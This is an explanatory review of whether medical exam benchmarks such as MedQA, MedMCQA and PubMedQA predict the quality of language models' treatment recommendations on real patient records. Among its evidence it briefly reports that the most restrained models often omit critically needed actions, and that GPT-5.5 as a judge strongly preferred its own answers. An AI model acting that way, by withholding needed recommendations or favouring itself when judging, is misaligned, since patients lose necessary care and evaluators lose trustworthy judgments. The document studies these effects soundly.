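# Medical question-answering accuracy as a predictor of treatment quality on real patient records

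## What exam questions measure and what a treatment recommendation requires

A large language model is a computer model that learns from text and answers in text. A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the share of questions it gets right. Developers often use this score to support claims about a model's medical ability. Doctors instead use medical knowledge to make a treatment recommendation, which is a proposed next treatment or sequence of treatments for a particular patient at a particular time. They base it on the patient record, which includes the notes, laboratory results, prescriptions and other entries that a clinic keeps on the patient. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts performance on the task that matters, which for medical benchmarks is recommending treatment.

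### Three benchmarks

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from real and mock questions, free online, for the medical licensing exams of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Reported "MedQA" scores usually refer to the American part, which has 12,723 questions. To comply with copyright law, the researchers deleted one wrong option at random from each question, leaving four, so the benchmark is slightly easier than the exam. Of 100 American questions they sampled, 98 described a patient. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. The question gives his sexual history, temperature, urine microscopy and a negative culture, plus some irrelevant details (an insulin pump, a mother with rheumatoid arthritis), and the candidate has to name the most likely cause, which is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. Other questions ask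 for the best treatment, so the candidate must work out the diagnosis before choosing a therapy.

MedMCQA is larger than MedQA, and its questions are much shorter. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collects 193,155 questions from two postgraduate entrance exams for Indian medical graduates and from mock tests for them. The average question is about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, compared with 117 in MedQA. Many questions have some bearing on treatment. In a sample that the researchers sorted by hand, 22% of the answers were drug names and 11% were doses. But the subject mix is an odd match for hospital care. Dentistry makes up 19.6% of the test set and general medicine 6.1%, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026). *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) describes MedMCQA as more centred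 on knowledge and the American questions as more centred on problem-solving, which fits the difference in length.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from the titles of research articles rather than from exams. The task is to answer yes, no or maybe from the article's abstract with the conclusion removed. Two medical students labelled 1,000 such items, one with access to the conclusion and one without. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any item they still could not agree on. Nearly all the items (96.5% of a sample of 200) require reasoning about numbers, and about a quarter concern whether a therapy is good or necessary.

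Three public lists indicate the top scores: Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), Wizwand's *Text evaluation on MedMCQA* (2026), which collects results from elsewhere, and the official PubMedQA leaderboard.

| | MedQA (US part) | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the test set | 1,273 | 6,150 | 500 |
| Score without any knowledge | 25%, by guessing | about 25%, by guessing | 55.2%, by always answering "yes" |
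| Human score | none given | 90%, average of "merit candidates" | 78.0%, one annotator |
| Best model in the original paper | 36.7% | 47% | 68.1% |
| Top listed score | 96.5% (o1) | 86.1% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 82.0% (GPT-4 with Medprompt, a prompting method) |

The human figures need careful interpretation. Jin, Pan and colleagues deliberately reported none, because the best medical students get almost full marks and the weakest fail, so a single number would mean little. The 90% for MedMCQA describes strong candidates rather than typical ones. The 78% for PubMedQA is how often one student, who could not see the conclusions, agreed with the final answer key. The student who could see them reached only 90.4%, which suggests that choosing between "yes" and "maybe" depends partly on personal judgment.

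### Which of them still separate models

MedQA is saturated, meaning that models score so close to the top that the remaining differences carry almost no information. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, saying that almost all recent ones score over 95%, although its own table lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 92.06%. Vals AI used a sample of 2,000 questions, which gives a score of 96.5% a sampling error of about 0.8 points either way. The top eleven models all fall within that margin. Vals AI also notes that the questions have been public since 2020 and may be in training data, in which case high scores could partly reflect memorization.

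It is harder to tell whether the other two benchmarks, PubMedQA and MedMCQA, are saturated. Stanford AIMS's database entries *MedHELM PubMedQA* and *MedHELM MedMCQA* list both as not saturated, based on the answers of 13 models. That seems right for MedMCQA, since the top listed score is still below that of good human candidates. Scores on PubMedQA seem to have stopped improving. Its leaderboard has had no new entry since April 2024, and the best score on it is only four points above the single annotator's. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that longer reasoning raised the scores of OpenAI's open-weight models on almost every dataset except PubMedQA and one other. It is plausible that the remaining errors on PubMedQA come from the labels as much as from the models, though nobody has shown this.

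A practising physician who reviewed sample questions for Warner and colleagues found many that no one could answer as written. One MedMCQA question is about the correct blade angle for scaling teeth, but its four options are "A", "B", "C" and "D", presumably because the image is missing. Flawed questions therefore account for some of the gap between 86% and 100%, and a perfect score would be a reason for suspicion.

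Scores also depend on how answers are marked and which questions are used. Command R+ ranks last on Vals AI's list at 2.65%, far worse than guessing, and Vals AI reports that the model had trouble giving its answer in the required format. A "MedMCQA score" can also refer to different sets of questions. Warner and colleagues used 4,180, which is close to the size of the development set (from one of the two Indian exams) and well short of the 6,150 in the test set (from the other). Anyone who wants to relate these scores to a clinical measure should first check both the marking and the question set.

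### One item worked through

Jin, Dhingra and colleagues introduce PubMedQA with a question that closely resembles a treatment decision: "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" Statins lower cholesterol. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm and a common complication of heart surgery, and bypass grafting routes blood around blocked heart arteries. The abstract concerns 221 patients who had the operation at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. Atrial fibrillation developed in 16% of the patients in the statin group and 33% of the others (p = 0.005). The model is given these figures without the abstract's conclusion that statins seem to reduce the complication, and the correct answer is "yes".

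To earn the point, a model has to find the comparison, see that 16 is less than 33, and recognise that the difference is statistically significant. It does not have to judge the study's quality. Under the labelling rules, annotators chose "yes" if the results in the paper pointed that way, so the answer is, in the researchers' words, "not universal but context-dependent". For the question of whether patients benefit from some drug X, the researchers note that certainly not all of them will, but settle on "yes" wherever the treated and untreated groups differ significantly. The statin key is correct by that rule.

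PubMedQA's "yes" is correct about the abstract. But the hospital compared patients who were taking statins with patients who were not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways that affect heart rhythm. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning the drug by chance. *Perioperative Rosuvastatin in Cardiac Surgery* (Zheng, Jayaram and colleagues, 2016) reports such a trial, called STICS. The researchers assigned 1,922 patients awaiting elective heart surgery to 20 mg a day of rosuvastatin, one of the statins, or to a placebo, and monitored their heart rhythm for five days after the operation. Atrial fibrillation occurred in 21.1% of the rosuvastatin group and 20.5% of the placebo group (odds ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.30). No subgroup benefited. Acute kidney injury was 5.4 percentage points more common with the drug, or about one extra case for every 19 patients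 treated. PubMedQA was released three years after the trial was published, with "yes" as the correct answer, so a model that answered "no" because of STICS would be marked wrong.

The true answer is not clearly "no". Li, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Perioperative statin administration with decreased risk of postoperative atrial fibrillation*, pooled 18 randomized trials with 3,995 participants and still found less atrial fibrillation with statins (relative risk 0.69), though only in bypass patients and with results that varied considerably between trials. *The Role of Statins in the Management of Patients*, a review, cites an analysis in which atorvastatin cut the risk by 65% while rosuvastatin had no effect, and describes the reason as mainly unknown. In TCTMD's *STICS*, a news report on the trial, one commentator suspected that patients had started the drug too late to benefit. Casadei,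 one of the trial's authors, did not think the choice of statin explained the result, because some smaller studies had favoured rosuvastatin as well. A large trial with continuous monitoring probably deserves more weight than a pool of small trials with conflicting results. Still, a cardiologist could defend more than one answer to a question for which the benchmark accepts only one.

### What the record adds

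To recommend whether a particular patient due for bypass surgery next week should start a statin, a model still needs the knowledge in the abstracts, but it also needs several other things.

Recommending a treatment requires finding the relevant facts in the patient's record, where nobody has collected them into a paragraph. One such fact is whether the patient already takes a statin. A third of the patients in STICS had been taking one and stopped before enrolling, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Statin Therapy in Cardiac Surgery* (2016). Kidney function also matters. The trial excluded anyone with a creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function) above 2.3 mg/dl, so it doesn't show whether such patients would benefit, and its results on harm are worrying for them. Finding these facts can go wrong in ways that have little to do with medicine. Warner and colleagues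 had models carry out tasks in an electronic record system and looked at 70 cases that a smaller Qwen3 model solved and a much larger one missed. In 51 of them, the larger model had referred to the wrong patient. The larger model did better on the question-type benchmarks in the same suite.

Patient records can also leave out relevant information. A medication list without a statin may mean that the patient takes none, or that another clinic prescribes it. Exam writers make sure that each question contains enough information and has exactly one best option, and candidates can rely on both. In practice, the right next step may be a phone call or a repeat blood test, but a candidate gets credit for that on a multiple-choice question only if it is one of the options.

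A treatment recommendation also depends on the patient's other illnesses and wishes. People who need a bypass have coronary artery disease, and according to the TCTMD report, doctors give them statins to prevent later heart attacks and similar events, not necessarily to keep the heart rhythm steady after surgery. So a statin may be right for this patient even if the answer to the PubMedQA question is "no", or wrong even if the answer is "yes". For example, the patient's kidneys may be failing, or the patient may have had bad muscle pain on the drug and not want it again, but neither fact would change the answer key.

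A treatment recommendation may also need to specify when to start, which "yes", "no" and "maybe" cannot express. Patients in STICS took rosuvastatin for up to eight days before surgery and five days after, and if the commentator in the news report is right, starting earlier might have changed the result. A patient whose operation is tomorrow morning can't start earlier, so the sensible recommendation could be to wait until the patient has recovered.

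Finally, treatment requires further decisions after the first, such as whether to stop a drug if creatinine rises on the second day. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models have the least information to draw on for these later decisions. American doctors seeking board certification complete a residency that typically lasts as long as their academic medical schooling, during which they see firsthand what treatments do to patients. Kaul and Khurshid reviewed the training data of recent medical models and found that the only broad class trained on real treatments together with their outcomes was a set of small models that process coded medical events instead of language. This finding depends on what developers disclose, and it does not prove that a model trained on text must treat badly, since journals and guidelines report many outcomes secondhand. But it is a reason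 not to assume that a model that answers questions well will also treat patients well.

Scoring a treatment recommendation is also harder than scoring a multiple-choice answer. The scorer must compare the recommendation with a reference standard, which could be a guideline, expert opinion, the treatment the patient received, or the patient's outcome. These standards can conflict for the same patient.

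### Three meanings of "predict"

People who say that benchmark scores do or do not predict clinical performance may have any of three claims in mind.

The strongest claim is a guarantee that a model scoring above some level gives adequate care. Licensing exams work roughly this way for people, and descriptions of benchmarks often borrow the language of licensing. Pal and colleagues call their questions "a comprehensive evaluation of a medical practitioner's professional skills". But doctors also complete years of supervised practice, and licensing bodies trust the exam and the practice together. A single high-scoring model that treats patients badly would refute the guarantee.

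A weaker claim is that, of two models, the one with the higher benchmark score makes better treatment recommendations. This could be true even if neither model's recommendations are good enough. Testing the claim requires benchmark and clinical scores for a range of models. Researchers usually summarize the results with a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how similarly the two scores rank the models.

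The last claim is that if a model answers a question correctly, it will treat the corresponding patient correctly. The statin item tests this claim. Averages over whole benchmarks cannot settle it, because that requires pairing questions with patients and comparing the same model's results on both.

A hypothetical example shows that one of these claims can hold while another fails. Suppose model A answers 95% of questions correctly and model B 85%, and doctors accept A's recommendation for 60% of patients and B's for 50%. The ranking claim holds for this pair, but the guarantee fails unless a clinic can tolerate four unacceptable recommendations in ten. These figures don't settle the matching claim. If A's recommendations are acceptable 60% of the time whether or not it answered the matching question correctly, then a correct answer is no evidence that its recommendation for a particular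 patient is acceptable, even though A is the better model overall.

Most disputes over medical benchmarks mix the ranking claim, that models with higher scores give better treatment recommendations, with the guarantee, that a high score ensures good ones. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two products sold to doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 benchmark items, and the general models scored higher. A hospital that chooses its software on this basis is relying on the ranking claim. An example of terrible advice from GPT-5 refutes the guarantee, which the hospital may never have believed, but not the ranking. Warner and colleagues also reject the guarantee when they warn that benchmark performance "is not equivalent to clinical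 competence", but their warning is compatible with a near-perfect rank correlation.

The ranking claim is the easiest to check because it needs only two sets of scores for the same models. But because the benchmark is saturated, its scores barely separate the eleven models at the top of Vals AI's list. A study of only those models could find a correlation near zero even if medical knowledge helps in treating patients. A fair test has to include weaker models or harder questions.

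## Comparing benchmark rankings with clinical rankings across models

The largest collection of benchmark and clinical scores for the same models comes from published papers. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, started with 19,322 papers and kept 168 that compared at least three language models on a clinical task. These papers supplied 702 scores for 85 models on 195 tasks. MedQA had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the clinical scores, and PubMedQA only 0.39. (Both figures are Spearman's coefficient, the usual measure of rank correlation.)

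Kim and Yoon took the benchmark scores from articles, technical reports and developers' descriptions of their models, but 42.4% of the medical scores were missing. They filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which predicts missing values from the values that are present. For example, a model might have scores on MedMCQA and on the medical parts of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but none on MedQA. The method would then estimate its MedQA score from the MedQA scores of models with similar results on other benchmarks. To test the predictions, Kim and Yoon hid a tenth of the known scores and predicted those too. The predictions for the medical benchmarks were off by two points on average.

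Leaving out the imputed scores barely changes the main results. MedQA correlates with the clinical scores at 0.60 and PubMedQA at 0.38. But MedQA drops from first to third, slightly behind the clinical knowledge and medical genetics parts of MMLU, and the correlation for the anatomy part rises from 0.30 to 0.54. It is therefore safer to say that MedQA predicts the clinical scores moderately well than that it predicts them best.

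Many papers named a commercial model without its version, so Kim and Yoon paired its clinical score with the benchmark score of the newest version available some months before the paper appeared. Any wrong guesses probably make the correlations look a little weaker than they are.

### A mathematics test predicts almost as well

Two benchmarks with no medical content correlate with the clinical scores. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlates at 0.54, level with MedMCQA and well above PubMedQA. HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short computer programs, correlates at 0.52. Imputation does not explain this, because Kim and Yoon imputed the medical and general benchmarks separately, and GSM8K's correlation is slightly higher (0.57) without the imputed scores.

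The most likely explanation is that training a larger model on more and better text usually improves its mathematics, programming and medicine together. Across the 51 models with scores on both, MedQA and GSM8K correlate at 0.91. MedQA correlates more strongly with the general benchmarks (0.87 on average) than with the other medical ones (0.81). PubMedQA correlates weakly with both groups, at 0.44 and 0.48. Kim and Yoon suggest that this is because the benchmark resembles summarizing research more than clinical reasoning, though noisy labels could also weaken the correlations.

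MedQA scores may predict clinical performance mainly because both improve as models get newer and larger. Height predicts reading ability among schoolchildren for a similar reason, since both increase with age, but it predicts very little among children of the same age. If the comparison holds, MedQA scores can separate a new, large model from an old, small one, as mathematics scores also can, but they predict very little about which of two models of similar age and size will perform better clinically.

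MedQA probably also measures something specifically medical. If all the coefficients came from the same models, MedQA would still correlate with clinical performance at about 0.28 among models with equal GSM8K scores, while GSM8K would correlate at only about 0.02 among models with equal MedQA scores. But the coefficients come from different sets of models, so this calculation is only weak evidence.

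A common cause also implies that raising the exam score alone will not improve treatment. Developers can raise the score by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, on exam-style medical questions. Kim and Yoon found that medically fine-tuned models did not do substantially better on the clinical tasks than general models of similar size. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several fine-tuned models with strong gains on MedQA, including MedGemma-4B, did worse than their base models on MR-Bench, a benchmark built from real clinical records. Yet MedGemma-4B did better than its base model across the question-type benchmarks that Warner and colleagues ran, with an average win rate against other models of 0.378, compared with 0.321 for the base model.

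Fine-tuning on medical text may still help with treatment. These examples involve small models, and the training material may matter more than the fine-tuning itself. But a benchmark score is a less reliable predictor of treatment quality when the developer has trained the model on similar questions.

### What counted as clinical performance

Few of the clinical scores that Kim and Yoon describe as "real-world" performance came from anything like a clinic, and none reflected what happened to a patient after treatment. Of the 702 scores, 66% came from multiple-choice questions and the rest from human raters. By source, 39% came from clinical vignettes (short case descriptions), 23% from quizzes and 16% from board exams, which doctors take to qualify in a specialty. Some vignettes drew on real patient data, while others came from published case reports or were written by a language model.

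Much of the 0.59 correlation reflects similarity between MedQA and other exams. MedQA correlates at 0.76 with performance on board exams and 0.66 with quizzes, but only 0.54 with vignettes and 0.36 with the mixed group of other sources. The answer format seems to matter less, with a correlation of 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 for tasks with human raters. This is some evidence that MedQA predicts more than the ability to pick an option.

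The correlation also depends on what the task asks the model to do.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 |
| Information extraction | 13 | 0.28 |

The high correlation in the top row favors using MedQA to choose a model for treatment recommendations, but it is based on five tasks, and "treatment" here means recommending or assessing a plan for a given scenario. Long-term care and decisions after the first treatment fall under "overall management", where the correlation is 0.48. A treatment recommendation for a real patient can involve both categories. Pooling the two rows, with each task counted equally, gives a correlation of about 0.56, close to the figure for all tasks.

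The low figure for information extraction also matters because a model has to find the relevant facts in a record before it can recommend anything. If MedQA scores are a poor predictor of performance on that step, they could rank models accurately for neat case descriptions but not for real records.

The split by medical field is harder to interpret. The correlation ranges from 0.87 in orthopaedic and procedural medicine (9 tasks) to 0.38 in general internal medicine (22 tasks). Some of this variation must be chance, and Kim and Yoon left medical field out of their later modelling because papers categorized it inconsistently. Still, the low correlation in general internal medicine is discouraging, because that field has the most tasks and covers a large share of hospital care.

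### Three or four models at a time

Kim and Yoon calculated a coefficient within each task and averaged the results, giving tasks with larger samples more weight. The 0.59 is that average, not a single coefficient across all 85 models. The average task compared 3.6 models. The breakdown by source covers only 94 of the 195 tasks, and averaging its groups in proportion to their tasks also gives 0.59, so the overall figure was probably calculated from those 94 tasks alone.

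Spearman's coefficient is very coarse with so few models. Its formula, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With three models, n(n² − 1) is 24, so the coefficient is 1 − Σd²/4. If the benchmark ranks the models A, B, C, there are six possible clinical orders and only four possible coefficients.

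| Clinical order | Σd² | Spearman's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B or B, A, C | 2 | 0.5 |
| B, C, A or C, A, B | 6 | −0.5 |
| C, B, A | 8 | −1 |

A task with only three models cannot give a rank correlation of 0.59. The nearest possible value is 0.5, which means that two neighbouring models are in the wrong order on the benchmark. Even a correlation of 1 is weak evidence, because a random order produces it one time in six.

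Suppose that each of the five treatment tasks compared three models and counted equally. If the benchmark and clinical rankings matched on three tasks and differed by one swap of neighbouring models on the other two, the average rank correlation would be exactly 0.80. Reversing one of the three matching rankings would lower the average to 0.40. Random rankings would produce an average of 0.80 or more less than 1% of the time, so MedQA scores and performance on these tasks are probably related. Five tasks are too few to show whether this relationship is stronger than the one for management.

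The choice of models probably increased the agreement between benchmark and clinical rankings. OpenAI's GPT family accounts for just over half of the 702 scores, and many papers from 2023 and 2024 probably compared GPT-4 with its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5. Almost any test would rank those two correctly. The literature search also ended in January 2025, too early to include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

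### When all the models score well

A hospital choosing a model today will consider only good ones, whose MedQA scores are close together. Because the scores vary less, they correlate more weakly with treatment quality among these models than across a wider range of models, a statistical problem called range restriction.

A simple calculation shows how much a narrower range of benchmark scores lowers the correlation. Suppose that clinical performance equals a multiple of the benchmark score plus the effect of everything else, such as skill at reading records. With a correlation of 0.59, the benchmark accounts for 0.59², or about 35%, of the variance in clinical performance, and everything else accounts for 65%. Now take a group of models whose benchmark scores spread a quarter as widely. Variance is proportional to the square of the spread, so the benchmark's part falls to a sixteenth, from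 0.348 to 0.022, while the other part stays at 0.652. The benchmark now accounts for 0.022/0.674, or 3.2%, of the total variance, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.18.

The correlation would be 0.34 if the spread had only halved, and 0.07 if it had shrunk to a tenth. These figures are approximate because they assume a straight-line relationship and the formula strictly applies to ordinary rather than rank correlations. Since the 0.59 is an average within tasks, "a quarter" means a quarter of the spread among the few models in a typical task.

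Since this calculation uses the same relationship between benchmark scores and treatment quality throughout, a correlation of 0.18 among leading models would show only that small differences in benchmark score are a poor basis for choosing among them.

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines. The worst model got 311 right and the best 318. The rank correlations between these scores and performance on two sets of open-ended clinical tasks were −0.18 and −0.40. Zhao and colleagues rightly call the correlations uninformative, rather than evidence that models with better knowledge of guidelines do worse in practice, because all ten models were within seven questions of one another and a few lucky answers could change the whole order.

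Flawed questions, like the MedMCQA one whose options are four letters, make small differences even less reliable. Suppose that 3% of MedQA's 1,273 test questions, or 38, are unanswerable. If two models guess at these, luck will typically change the gap between their scores by about four questions, or 0.3 points. That hardly matters when one model scores 60% and the other 90%, but it does when they score 95.8% and 96.1%. A wrong answer key is worse, because a model loses the point for answering correctly. This could realistically happen with strong models, since Warner and colleagues note that some new ones can correct poor reference answers.

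The order of the answer options can also affect the score. On a small medical reasoning test called M-ARC, the accuracy of xAI's Grok 4 varied by 11 percentage points between runs when Warner and colleagues shuffled the options, and by 2 points when they kept the order fixed. Other leading models varied by about 5 points with shuffling. A one-point difference between two models on a single run of such a test therefore doesn't show which is more accurate.

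### Results from newer models

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports newer correlations that include reasoning models. The study tested 31 models on the same 100 cases, which avoids piecing together a ranking from tasks with three or four models each. The cases came from real consultations in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice about patients. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and the researchers scored each model's plan against those ratings.

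Each model's plans are scored on three measures. "Safety" is high when a plan contains few harmful errors, and serious errors count more. "Completeness" is the share of cases in which the model recommends every highly appropriate action. "Restraint" is high when the model sticks to clearly appropriate actions and avoids those of uncertain value.

Wu and colleagues compared these measures with MedQA and four general benchmarks. Only three correlations were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Safety had a rank correlation of 0.66 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.63 with LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. MedQA correlated with Restraint, at 0.69, but not significantly with Safety. No benchmark correlated significantly with Completeness.

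Two general benchmarks predicted Safety, but the medical exam MedQA did not, which fits with general ability being a common cause of benchmark scores and Safety. Range restriction may explain why MedQA did not predict Safety, since the tested models were recent and many probably scored near the top. But that would make MedQA's correlation with Restraint surprising. This correlation may come from one developer's models. Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's models tended towards Restraint, and these models also do well on MedQA.

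Models that scored higher on Restraint tended to score lower on Completeness, with a correlation of −0.69 across all the models and combinations of models that Wu and colleagues tried. The most restrained model, o3-mini, scored 69% on Restraint but had the lowest Completeness, recommending everything it should in only 28% of cases. Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 77% of the severely harmful errors. A hospital that picked a model by its MedQA score might get one that often leaves out something important, even though it rarely suggests anything dubious.

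A model's rank on one clinical test may not even predict its rank on another. Zhao and colleagues gave the ten models 852 written scenarios that stated the clinical question, and 365 real laboratory reports in which the models had to find the problem. The two rankings correlated at only 0.19. OpenEvidence came seventh on the scenarios and first on the laboratory reports. Range restriction does not explain the low correlation, because scores varied widely on both tests, from 0.29 to 0.66 on the scenarios and from 0.18 to 0.45 on the reports.

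Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, which includes Kim and Yoon's 0.59. The scoring may also have affected the ranking, because models earned points for naming a supporting source, most often a Chinese guideline, although the prompts did not ask for one.

### General models against clinical tools

The best-known dispute over such rankings is about whether general models or specialized clinical tools are better. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, Vishwanath and colleagues compared three general models with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. They used exam questions, real queries from physicians, and HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The general models beat the clinical tools on all three tests, but the top model varied by test.

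This pattern can occur even when the two rankings are moderately correlated. For example, if a benchmark ranks three general models 1, 2 and 3 and two clinical tools 4 and 5, and a clinical test reverses the order within each group, the clinical ranks are 3, 2, 1, 5 and 4, and Spearman's coefficient is 0.5. The benchmark correctly places the general models above the clinical tools, but the model it ranks first is the worst of the three general models on the clinical test. A buyer who has already decided on a general model could therefore do worse by following the benchmark than by choosing at random.

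It is also uncertain whether the general models are the better group. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer of the first version wrote that the study had "fundamental flaws" in its design and inferences, but allowed that the basic observation about benchmark scores might be right. A later study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite order. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. They judged questions in their own specialties and did not know which system had written which answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate.

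One reason to be careful with this result is that OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, and just over half of the physicians had an account with it. Its lead was smaller among physicians without an account, though it did not disappear. Answer length also played a part, since every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

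The choice of questions does not seem to explain the reversal. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, where Vishwanath and colleagues had found the general models ahead, and the physicians again preferred OpenEvidence. The systems were newer versions, which could account for some of the difference, but the scoring had also changed from fixed criteria to a specialist's choice between two answers. When Feng and colleagues had language models judge the same pairs, the resulting rankings mostly had the same winner as the physicians' ranking but differed in the order below it, and GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers.

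Two other comparisons favour the clinical tools. In a 2026 revision of their study, Wu and colleagues found that several of these tools gave better management advice than the leading general models. Zhao and colleagues ranked the two medical systems they tested first and second overall, although they used OpenEvidence through its website and most of the others through an API. The general models' lead on exam questions and HealthBench therefore seems a weak guide to which group gives doctors better advice. None of these studies followed patients. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article on the dispute, Spichak points to a lack of independent evaluations and of real-world data on whether either kind of system improves patients' outcomes.

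## What happens to scores when the input is a real record

Most of the clinical tests that Kim and Yoon collected were exam questions or short written cases. In June 2026, the trade press covered a test that uses real records, which read differently. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reported that the highest-performing model scored as high as 92 on medical exams but only 44.8 on tasks from patient care. Readers could take this to mean that a model loses half its ability when it moves from the exam to the clinic.

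*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 92 and 44.8, but they belong to different models. The 92 is DeepSeek-R1's result on American licensing questions in another group's study, and the 44.8 is Gemini-2.5-Flash's result on the new benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2 on BRIDGE, so using the same model for both scores barely changes the gap. The bigger problem is that the exam score and the BRIDGE score are on different scales.

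### What the 44.8 averages

BRIDGE has 87 tasks from 59 datasets in nine languages. Of these tasks, 68 use hospital notes or case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. Wu, Gu and colleagues ran 95 models and averaged each model's scores over all the tasks, although the metric depends on the type of task. When a model chooses a label, the score is accuracy. When it extracts items from a note, such as every symptom and its severity, the score is F1, which is lower if the model includes wrong items or misses correct ones. When it writes text, the score is ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases the text shares with a reference answer.

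| Type of task | Marking | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Classifying a text | Accuracy | 70.9 |
| Finding medical terms | F1 | 49.4 |
| Judging how similar two texts are | Accuracy | 48.5 |
| Summarizing | ROUGE | 34.7 |
| Finding events and their details | F1 | 31.8 |
| Answering questions in free text | ROUGE | 18.4 |
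| Assigning standard medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

A hypothetical model with the best score in every row would average 43.9 if all rows counted equally, so the headline figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

ROUGE is an especially poor guide to whether medical advice is right. Suppose the reference answer is "Stop the metformin until kidney function recovers" (metformin is a diabetes drug). "Hold metformin while creatinine is raised" is nearly the same advice, but it shares only one word with the reference and scores about 15 out of 100. "Continue the metformin until kidney function recovers" is the opposite advice and scores about 85.

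Some of the lost points also reflect each dataset's conventions. When the researchers showed the models five solved examples before each task, 91 of the 95 models improved. Gemini-1.5-Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest overall score in the study. A model can learn from five randomly chosen examples which labels the annotators used and how long an answer should be, but it can't learn much medicine from them.

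The 44.8% is an average of accuracy, F1 and word overlap, so it doesn't show that the model handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks, as Medical Economics also concluded. Models did have some real weaknesses, such as assigning standard codes, where they scored only about 15% even with examples. That matters a great deal for billing but much less for choosing a treatment.

### Few of the tasks ask for a treatment

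BRIDGE places some of its tasks at a "treatment and intervention" stage of care, but that label covers extracting and summarizing information as well as deciding what to do. Other collections describe their tasks more clearly, and few of those tasks involve treatment.

In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 37 benchmarks chosen to cover health-system work from diagnosis to scheduling. Two of the benchmarks come under "planning treatments", and in one of these, Medec, models judge whether a clinical narrative contains an error. Only the other, MTSamples Replicate, has a model read a transcribed medical report and write a treatment plan. Three language models then rate the plan for accuracy, completeness and clarity against a reference plan. In the published example, the patient is a one-year-old at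 a routine check-up, and the reference plan is a single order for a blood lead test. A model that also suggested vaccinations might have given better advice, but the raters could not tell that from the reference plan.

The researchers checked the jury against practising clinicians and found an agreement of 0.47, slightly higher than the 0.43 among the clinicians. But the check covered only 56 answers, all of them visit notes or replies to patients' questions, so it doesn't show how well the jury judges treatment plans. MedHELM's scores for "clinical decision support" (0.63 to 0.77) can't be used instead, because that category includes MedQA, MedMCQA and two similar question sets.

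*EHRBench* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2026) has 960,067 questions across three tasks, one of which is treatment. The records are hospital stays from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and from a private database at Emory Healthcare. From the coded events of one stay, a medical language model picks out a condition and a treatment, such as high blood sugar and insulin. A program searches research abstracts for evidence that one treats the other, and drops the pair if it finds none or finds evidence against it. The program then removes any wrong options that the abstracts link to the patient's condition. The tested model sees a few coded events from the stay and chooses among four to six treatments.

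This filtering keeps the answer key unambiguous, but it also removes the choices that doctors find hard. A model rarely has to choose between two drugs that both treat the condition, and it doesn't see the laboratory values that might determine which is better. That probably explains why treatment was the easiest task. The 31 models averaged 69.3% on treatment, 55.0% on diagnosis and 46.7% on predicting the diagnoses at the patient's next stay. Xie and colleagues point out that drug labels and guidelines state which drug treats which disease. The treatment questions therefore test much the same knowledge as an exam, even though they come from real patients.

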